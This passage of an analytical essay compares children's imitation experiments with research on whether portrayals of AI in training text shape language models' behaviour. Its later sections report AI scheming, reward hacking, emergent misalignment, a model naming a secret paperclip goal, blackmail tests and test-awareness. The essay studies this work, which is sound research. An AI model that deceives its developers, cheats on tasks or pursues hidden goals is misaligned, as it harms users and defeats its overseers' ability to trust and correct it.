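In both experiments, the two-year-olds' choices fell about halfway between what the two rules predicted. They may have given some weight to the number of people and some to the number of repetitions, which is also how Haun and colleagues interpret the results. (Chimpanzees in the same experiments seemed to respond to the number of individuals but not to repetitions.) If children do give weight to repetition, the father who is always cooking might influence his son's idea of what men do more than Bussey and Perry allowed.

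The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Haun and colleagues report both preferences as statistically significant, but the first rests on a split of 27 balls to 16 and the second on a split of 23 to 13. If each ball were a fair coin toss, a split at least that uneven would occur about 13% of the time in either case. The balls were not really independent either, because a child who likes one section is likely to use it for all three balls.

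Haun and colleagues also point out that children could produce these results without recognising a majority, because a child who copies one person at random will usually copy somebody from the larger group. To test this, they suggest varying the size of the majority. If children copy at random, their choices should change in proportion to the size of the group, but if they recognise majorities, their choices should jump once more than half of the models agree.

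The same problem affects Perry and Bussey's first experiment, in which children copied a behaviour more when more models of their own sex performed it. A boy who picked one man at random and copied him would produce the same pattern, and he would need only a preference for men, not an idea of what men in general do.

*Children Conform to the Behavior of Peers*, which the same three researchers published in 2014, suggests that children copy others for approval as well as for information. Two-year-olds first worked out their own way of solving a problem and then watched several other children use a different one. They switched to the other children's way in about half of all instances, and switched much more often when those children were still in the room. If they had only been learning how to solve the problem, the other children's presence should have made little difference. Company also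 affected Serbin's three- and four-year-olds, who played with the other sex's toys most when they were alone.

### Recent work and the question of replication

Some recent research compares imitation in boys and girls but does not vary the sex of the model. In *Imitation fidelity increases with age in boys, but not in girls* (2024), Barbarroja, Ordin and colleagues tested 87 children aged three to six in Catalonia. An adult, usually one of the child's teachers, pushed a stick twice into the top of a device, which had no effect, and then once into the side, which pushed out a container with a potato crisp in it. The researchers scored each child from 0 to 7 on how exactly they copied these actions, including the useless ones.

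Boys copied more exactly as they got older. The rank correlation between age and score was 0.28 when the device was opaque and 0.32 when it was transparent. For girls, both correlations were close to zero. Barbarroja and colleagues suggest that girls learn earlier to treat an adult's way of doing something as the way it should be done.

Most of the adults, however, were women. The youngest boys may have copied less because they were watching someone of the other sex, and Barbarroja and colleagues mention Bussey and Perry's 1982 experiment as possible support for this. The experiment doesn't fit this explanation very well, because between the ages of three and six the boys would have had to lose their reluctance to copy women, whereas the Brisbane boys still rejected girls' choices at nearly nine. Equal numbers of male and female demonstrators would have shown whether the demonstrator's sex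 was the reason.

Barbarroja and colleagues also cite a 2021 study by Wang and colleagues, in which Chinese children aged three to five copied their own sex more when an adult's words drew attention to different norms for boys and girls. This agrees with Grace and colleagues' results and adds to the suspicion that the Brisbane effect arose partly because the procedure drew attention to sex.

None of these later experiments repeats Perry and Bussey's first 1979 experiment, so they support its result only indirectly. There is good evidence that three-year-olds tend to favour their own sex when they see one male and one female, and that they side with a majority. The evidence is weaker that two-year-olds respond to the number of people as well as the number of repetitions.

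These tendencies could produce the 1979 result without the process Perry and Bussey proposed. A boy who likes to follow both males and majorities might be especially likely to follow a majority of males, without ever forming an idea of what males do. The agreement effect is therefore fairly likely to be real, but their explanation of it is much less certain.

The two accounts predict different responses when several women make the same choice. Suppose a boy sees one man choose pineapple juice and one, two or four women choose orange. If he prefers what the majority chooses, each additional woman should make him more likely to choose orange. If he is working out which drink is for males, each additional woman should make orange seem more feminine and make him more likely to choose pineapple. The Brisbane experiment can't distinguish between these predictions because exactly four children approved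 of every object. A researcher would need about 64 boys in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between boys who saw one woman and boys who saw four, and Perry and Bussey's first experiment had 48 boys in total.

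## Experiments on language models trained on descriptions of AI

Psychologists can't choose what a child has seen before an experiment begins. The Brisbane boys already had nearly nine years of experience with boys and girls, and the researchers had to work around it. Someone who trains a language model can choose the text it is trained on, then train another from scratch on different text. Tice and colleagues put the cost of training each of their models at about $35,000.

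Portrayals of AI can affect a language model's behaviour as an assistant only if the model connects them with the role it is playing. The model also learns from a lot of text about other things, such as beavers, but we don't expect it to imitate them.

### Acting on descriptions from training

A language model could store many facts about AI assistants without using any of them when it answers as one. *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this problem with an example from philosophy. Brad Pitt wakes up with amnesia and reads in a newspaper that the actor Brad Pitt has to take medicine every day, but he won't look for the medicine until it occurs to him that he might be Brad Pitt.

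Berglund and colleagues tested a simpler ability, which they call out-of-context reasoning and others call out-of-context learning. A language model with this ability acts on statements from its training text that the current request doesn't repeat. They invented seven chatbots, each with one habit. Pangolin answered in German, Albatross answered incorrectly, and Aardvark responded to the name of a country with its international calling code. They trained language models further on descriptions of these habits, but no examples, and then asked questions under each chatbot's name. If someone asked Pangolin in English about the weather, any answer in German was correct.

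GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, was first trained on 300 identical copies of each description. It then responded correctly at most 6% of the time, compared with 2% before training, a difference the researchers attributed to noise in the scoring. They then had another language model reword each description in 300 ways, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", and accuracy rose to 17%. Rewording only a tenth of the copies was enough to raise accuracy above that of the untrained model.

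Varied wording therefore helped, while plain repetition had almost no effect on GPT-3. The two-year-olds who watched Haun and colleagues' box seemed to give repetition some weight. But 300 rewordings of one claim do not amount to 300 independent sources, so the result does not show that a language model takes account of how many sources agree.

GPT-3 is very weak by today's standards, so the 17% is mainly of historical interest. The gap between recalling a description and acting on it may matter more. Even the smallest language models learned to recall the descriptions almost perfectly when the researchers asked for them in a new way. This looks like the difference between learning and performance in children, but the cause may be different. Children who saw Bandura's model punished could copy him but had a reason not to, whereas a small language model may have been unable to turn a description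 into behaviour.

Accuracy fell further when the language model had to combine two facts. For example, if one document said that a company called Latent made Pangolin and another said that Pangolin replies in German, a request to Latent's assistant should also get a reply in German. The best score on tasks of this kind was 9%.

Another experiment suggests how such weak learning could still matter. The researchers used rewards to train a small language model to write film reviews as Pangolin. Each review scored from 0 to 1 for cheerfulness, plus 10 if it was in German. The request did not mention German. A version with no training text about Pangolin never received the bonus and levelled off at an average reward of 0.94. A version with that text answered in German 88% of the time after 500 steps of reward training. The description had made it likely enough to try German for the bonus to reinforce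 doing so. After that, it tended to use German under other chatbots' names too.

### When descriptions conflict

Text about AI is often contradictory, so Berglund and colleagues also tested how GPT-3 handled conflicting sources. They made up 60 chatbots and two news outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, which gave conflicting descriptions of each chatbot. For 40 of the chatbots, the training text also included unattributed descriptions that matched one outlet or the other. The researchers then asked GPT-3 about the remaining 20.

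| How often the unattributed text agreed with TechNews | How often GPT-3 gave the TechNews description |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

If GPT-3 had followed TechNews in proportion to the evidence, it would have done so 75% of the time in the third row, but it did so 92% of the time. Haun and colleagues suggested looking for a jump like this in children as a sign that they recognise majorities. A language model could show the same jump for a less interesting reason, because a program that always outputs its most likely answer will turn a mild preference into a nearly unanimous one. The forced choice between juices may have had a similar effect in Brisbane.

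GPT-3 also only had to recall a description here, not act on it. When the researchers tried to combine the two, their early results were inconclusive.

All these chatbots were fictitious, and in most of the tests the request named the chatbot to imitate. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a later experiment, in which Hua and colleagues trained a language model, Llama Nemotron, on documents about itself in 2025. According to the documents, Llama Nemotron added type hints, which are notes on what kind of data a program expects, only when it was being evaluated. After the training, it did add them when it was told, or could work out, that it was being evaluated. So a language model can act on claims that refer to it by name, although most portrayals of AI are about "AI" or "robots" and are much more loosely connected to any particular model.

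### Choosing one character from many

Marks and colleagues offer a general explanation for such results, one they say others had already proposed. To predict the next line of a novel or a web forum, a language model has to predict what the people in it would do, so in pretraining it learns to imitate a huge range of characters. Post-training then selects one character, the Assistant, and refines it. On this view, Pangolin was another character, and the model used the descriptions as evidence about how to play it.

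This view explains how portrayals of AI could affect a language model's behaviour. One of the first things a model learns in post-training is that the Assistant is an AI, so it may base the Assistant on the computers and robots in its training text. It may also draw on human characters. Anthropic, which makes the Claude assistants and employs all three authors, published a shorter account of the theory, the *persona selection model*. The company writes there that human-like behaviour seems to be the default and that it would not know how to train an assistant that wasn't human-like.

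A hypothetical calculation, which Marks and colleagues did not propose, illustrates why post-training might leave some of the influence of AI portrayals in place. Suppose pretraining leaves two candidates for the Assistant, a helpful character with a probability of 80% and a schemer with 20%. Post-training then supplies ten conversations containing the approved answer, which the helpful character would give 90% of the time and the schemer 60%. Each conversation multiplies the odds in favour of the helpful character by 1.5. After all ten, those odds have risen from 4 to 1 to about 231 to 1, and the schemer's probability has fallen to less than half a percent.

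But a schemer might answer questions about pasta and spreadsheets exactly as a helpful character would. Such conversations don't change the odds, so the schemer's share stays at 20% however many there are. If different portrayals of AI had lowered its starting share to 5%, it would end post-training at 5%. So the influence of pretraining should last longest in situations that post-training doesn't cover.

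### Evidence for the character-selection view

The view explains some behaviour that would otherwise seem strange. When researchers train a language model to write insecure code, it can start to express a wish to harm people, an effect they call emergent misalignment. Marks and colleagues point out that somebody who slips flaws into other people's code is more likely to be malicious in general, so the training is evidence that the model's character is malicious. If the user in the training examples asks for insecure code, writing it is merely obedient, and the training no longer has this effect.

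The researchers' most striking example involves Claude Opus 4. They wrote the start of its private reasoning, stopping just before it named its secret goal, and Claude continued with "making paperclips". It is very unlikely that anyone rewarded Claude for this in post-training, but an AI that turns the world into paperclips is a stock example in writing about AI takeover. Claude had clearly learned the stereotype. It is much less clear that the stereotype affects its ordinary behaviour, because the researchers had written the part of the reasoning that gave it a secret goal.

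Other evidence comes from language models' internal activity. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), researchers found patterns of activity that go with traits such as sycophancy. Adding a pattern from early in pretraining to the finished assistant still strengthened the trait. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could detect emotion from a language model's internal activity as accurately before post-training as after it.

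These results show that post-training reuses what the model learned in pretraining, but they don't show that it selects a ready-made character. Post-training that assembled a new character from existing parts would produce the same results. Marks and colleagues also caution that researchers may find reused patterns more often because they are easier to interpret.

Some behaviour doesn't fit the view well. When someone asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, it answered that this was incorrect, then that it was correct, and apologised for the confusion. Few characters in books talk like that. Marks and colleagues suggest that the language model was trying to play a consistent character and failing. They may be right, but if human-like behaviour supports the view and other behaviour counts as a failure to play the character, it is hard to say what would refute the view.

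Marks and colleagues also write that language models should learn from role models as human children do. Their comparison is general and is not based on experiments about whom children copy, so any inference from same-sex imitation to language models is an argument by analogy.

### Critics of the view

Readers accused *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems turn against their developers, of helping to cause what it described. Its forecasters replied in 2025 through the AI Futures Project. *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* mainly argues that post-training matters much more than pretraining. For example, Claude doesn't behave like the Terminator, despite all the text about the Terminator, but it does seem to share its developer's interest in altruism and animal rights, which most people who write on the internet care less about.

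The examples of Claude's good behaviour are good evidence about everyday conversation, which post-training covers thoroughly. One reader replied that a language model may fall back on characters from pretraining when it meets a situation unlike anything in post-training. The calculation above gives the same result, and the examples don't contradict it.

*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts the character-selection view as roughly true but argues that it gives little reassurance about the safety of superintelligent AI. Pretraining text contains no real example of such an AI, so a language model that became superintelligent would have to extrapolate from the characters it had learned, and might do so in a way nobody wanted.

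A selected character may also fail to carry over to new kinds of work. *character trained models can struggle to generalise* reports a test of small language models trained to play 11 characters. A classifier identified the character from chat with a score of 0.86 to 0.95, where 1 is perfect, but scored only 0.29 to 0.55 on emails the models wrote during longer tasks. The classifier was trained on chat, and business emails tend to sound alike, so some of the drop could come from the classifier rather than the models.

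### Four versions of the training text

Tice and colleagues directly tested whether portrayals of AI cause language models to misbehave. The February 2026 version of their paper compares models with 6.9 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Each model was trained on 500 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of web text and then, in a stage called midtraining, on 50 billion tokens of longer and better material.

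One version had ordinary text. For another, the researchers removed documents about AI and documents that mentioned robots or other intelligent non-humans negatively. The other two had ordinary text plus invented news articles, research papers, science fiction and other documents, which made up about 1% of the tokens. The invented documents showed AI systems behaving badly in high-stakes situations in one version and behaving well in the other.

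Each test question had two possible answers. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can make it follow the developers' goals or secretly follow the AI's own. The researchers told the language model that it was an AI and recorded how often it chose the misaligned answer, the one its developers would not want. They had written the invented documents around 2,671 of these questions. Another 1,503 were drawn from a textbook and had no matching documents. The table shows the share of misaligned answers before and after identical post-training.

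| Training text | Matched questions, before | Unmatched questions, before | Matched questions, after | Unmatched questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 41% | 39% |
| AI text filtered out | 31% | 22% | 31% | 26% |
| Misaligned portrayals added | 51% | 40% | 27% | 19% |
| Aligned portrayals added | 9% | 6% | 12% | 10% |

The aligned portrayals had by far the largest effect, and it extended to the unmatched questions. Guessing would produce 50% misaligned answers, so the rise from 45% to 51% with the misaligned portrayals might only mean that the answers became less consistent. The researchers trained just one language model on each mix, so their margins of error reflect eight ways of laying out the questions, not how much two language models trained on the same mix would differ.

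Removing text about AI lowered the share of misaligned answers by 14 points on the matched questions, which suggests that ordinary writing about AI does some harm. However, the filter removed technical articles on machine learning as well as stories about killer robots, so the experiment can't show which removal caused the drop.

### What post-training changed

Post-training hardly changed the version trained on ordinary text, which went from 45% to 41% on the matched questions. Tice and colleagues explain that their safety examples were mostly about users who ask for something dangerous, while the test was about AI systems that deceive people or seek power. As in the calculation with the schemer, post-training barely covered the situations that mattered. The experiment is therefore a fairly weak test of AI Futures Project's claim that post-training outweighs pretraining.

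When the researchers also told the language models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the share of misaligned answers to the matched questions was 34% after training on ordinary text and 9% after training on aligned portrayals. OLMo 2, an openly published language model of about the same size, got 8% with the same instruction and without any of the invented documents. A language model can therefore score well on this test without being trained on invented aligned portrayals.

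After post-training, the version with misaligned portrayals chose the misaligned answer 27% of the time, much less than the version with ordinary text. This is the opposite of what one would expect from self-fulfilling misalignment. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to target in post-training, which could be true.

Timing made a large difference. In other versions, the researchers added the misaligned documents only during midtraining or in a short extra stage at the end. Before post-training, the share of misaligned answers was 67% to 74% on the matched questions and 60% to 68% on the unmatched ones, well above guessing. After post-training, it was still 47% to 48% on the matched questions, compared with 41% for models trained on ordinary text. These results are the paper's best evidence that misaligned portrayals can make a language model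 behave worse.

### Quantity, agreement and closeness to the test

The late additions also show that quantity can't be the whole explanation. They came to about 500 million tokens, roughly a tenth of the 5.5 billion or so in the version with misaligned documents throughout, but had several times the effect because they came last. Even so, 500 million tokens is as much text as several thousand novels. AI Futures Project argued that one more story about a bad AI would make a negligible difference, and these results don't contradict that.

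The effect of agreement among portrayals is harder to assess. The misaligned documents all showed AI behaving badly and the aligned ones all showed it behaving well, and none of the 11 pretrained language models whose results Tice and colleagues tabulate was trained on a mixture of the two. These results don't show whether a set with 80% aligned portrayals would work nearly as well as a unanimous one, or whether the effect would drop sharply below some level of agreement.

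The researchers added the aligned documents to both filtered and ordinary text, which is the nearest thing to a test of conflicting portrayals of AI. On the matched questions, the share of misaligned answers before post-training was 4% with filtered text and 9% with ordinary text, so existing writing about AI weakened the effect of the aligned documents only slightly. The filter had flagged about 9% of the pretraining text, so the aligned documents, at 1%, were probably outnumbered. If the language model had simply followed the majority of what it read about AI, they should have had less influence. But much of the flagged text did not describe AI behaving badly, or describe its behavior at all, so this is only suggestive.

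How closely the documents resemble the test questions may explain more of the results than how many there are or how much they agree. For each matched question, the researchers generated about 2,800 documents in which an AI faced a similar situation and behaved well, and about as many in which it behaved badly. A model trained on either set had therefore seen many examples close to the question it was tested on. The unmatched questions are a fairer test, though they have the same format and cover many of the same dangers.

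In their appendices, Tice and colleagues also report trying gentler fiction, including a *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion. These stories totaled about 880 million tokens, more than the late additions of targeted documents, but they reduced misaligned answers much less. The researchers note that most of a novel's words are about scenery and characters other than the AI. A small language model may also struggle to apply a story about a kind robot to a decision about its own successor.

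The versions of the model barely differed on a test of the five personality traits that psychologists use most often, such as agreeableness and openness. If the model had learned something broad about what AI systems are like from the aligned documents, one might expect the personality scores to differ too.

The experiment also had no comparison with human characters, since none of the 11 mixes included documents in which human employees face the same choices. Researchers therefore can't tell whether a language model that learned from the aligned documents learned how AI systems behave or just how anyone in such a story behaves.

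An experiment in one appendix comes a little closer. The researchers wrote 28,872 stories about a virtuous being known only by a made-up symbol, trained a language model on them, and later told the model that it was that being. It then gave fewer misaligned answers than the version trained on ordinary text. This suggests that the label "AI" isn't special, and that a language model will draw on whatever it has read about the role it is given. But the researchers added the stories to filtered text, and filtering alone had already reduced misaligned answers, so part of the improvement may be due to the filtering.

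### Documents about reward hacking

Anthropic ran an earlier experiment on reward hacking, where an AI system gets credit for a task by cheating. According to AI Futures Project, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained Claude on one of two sets of fake documents. In one set, researchers had found that Claude constantly reward hacked, and in the other they had found that it never did. The version trained on the first set cheated more when it faced a hard task with an opportunity to cheat.

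These documents mentioned Claude by name, so they are more like the ones about Llama Nemotron than like science fiction. They also came after pretraining, when new material has more influence. Post-training that addressed behaviour removed most of the difference, while training that only taught Claude how to format its answers left some of it. AI Futures Project took this as support for its view. The character-selection view would also predict this result, because these kinds of post-training did cover situations where an honest character and a cheat would behave differently.

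### Whether the effects last

Tice and colleagues tested whether the effect of their documents survived further training on harmless material. They had reported in an online summary that such training pushed the language models back towards their behaviour before post-training. In the February 2026 version, they report no such return after training on multiple-choice questions and Python code.

The aligned portrayals did not protect against emergent misalignment. The researchers trained all four versions on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless suggestions about extreme sports, and every version became broadly misaligned. On the character-selection view, a language model that starts with a strong expectation of good AI behaviour should need more evidence to abandon it. Either the bad advice was strong enough evidence to overcome that expectation, or the expectation was weaker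 than one would infer from the 9%.

In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), OpenAI tried the same documents on a larger language model, about the size of its o4-mini. OpenAI trained one version on 230,000 aligned documents, another on 230,000 misaligned ones, and a third on neither. All three then went through post-training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

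On the questions from Tice and colleagues, the three versions ranked in the expected order, though the gaps were smaller. On seven tests of chat behaviour, the aligned and misaligned versions mostly scored about the same. The aligned version did better on a test of whether it would resort to blackmail, but the misaligned version did better on a test of concern for human well-being. In tasks where the model acted on its own over many steps, the averages for the three versions did not differ significantly.

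Language models trained on either set of documents behaved as well in chat as models trained on neither, or better. OpenAI suggests that reading about alignment may have made the subject more prominent for the models, however the AI in the story behaved. If so, the models were responding to the documents' topic rather than imitating the AI's behaviour, which would be a serious problem for the idea that language models imitate the AI systems they read about. OpenAI also warns that the documents may have made the models better at recognising when they were being tested.

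Safety training can't explain the failure. Either post-training in mathematics and coding overwhelmed the difference, or the difference never extended beyond questions like those in the documents. However, OpenAI added its documents only between pretraining and post-training, and it acknowledges that adding them earlier, or adding more of them, might work better.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (August 2026) tested adding material about a desired character from the start of pretraining. At the end of pretraining, the model scored 52.1% on a test of its intended values, against 49.3% for an ordinary model, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.23). On a test of risky behaviour, it did about four points better on average. Most of the gap between the two models appeared only after post-training designed to bring out the same character.

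Tice and colleagues, by contrast, found their largest differences before post-training. The two projects also found different effects of timing. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, extra material in midtraining reduced the risk score from 67.1% to 56.9%, but had little effect on a language model that had not seen such material from the start. Tice and colleagues got very large effects from documents added only at the end. The two projects used different documents, tests and post-training, so it is too early to say which result is more general.
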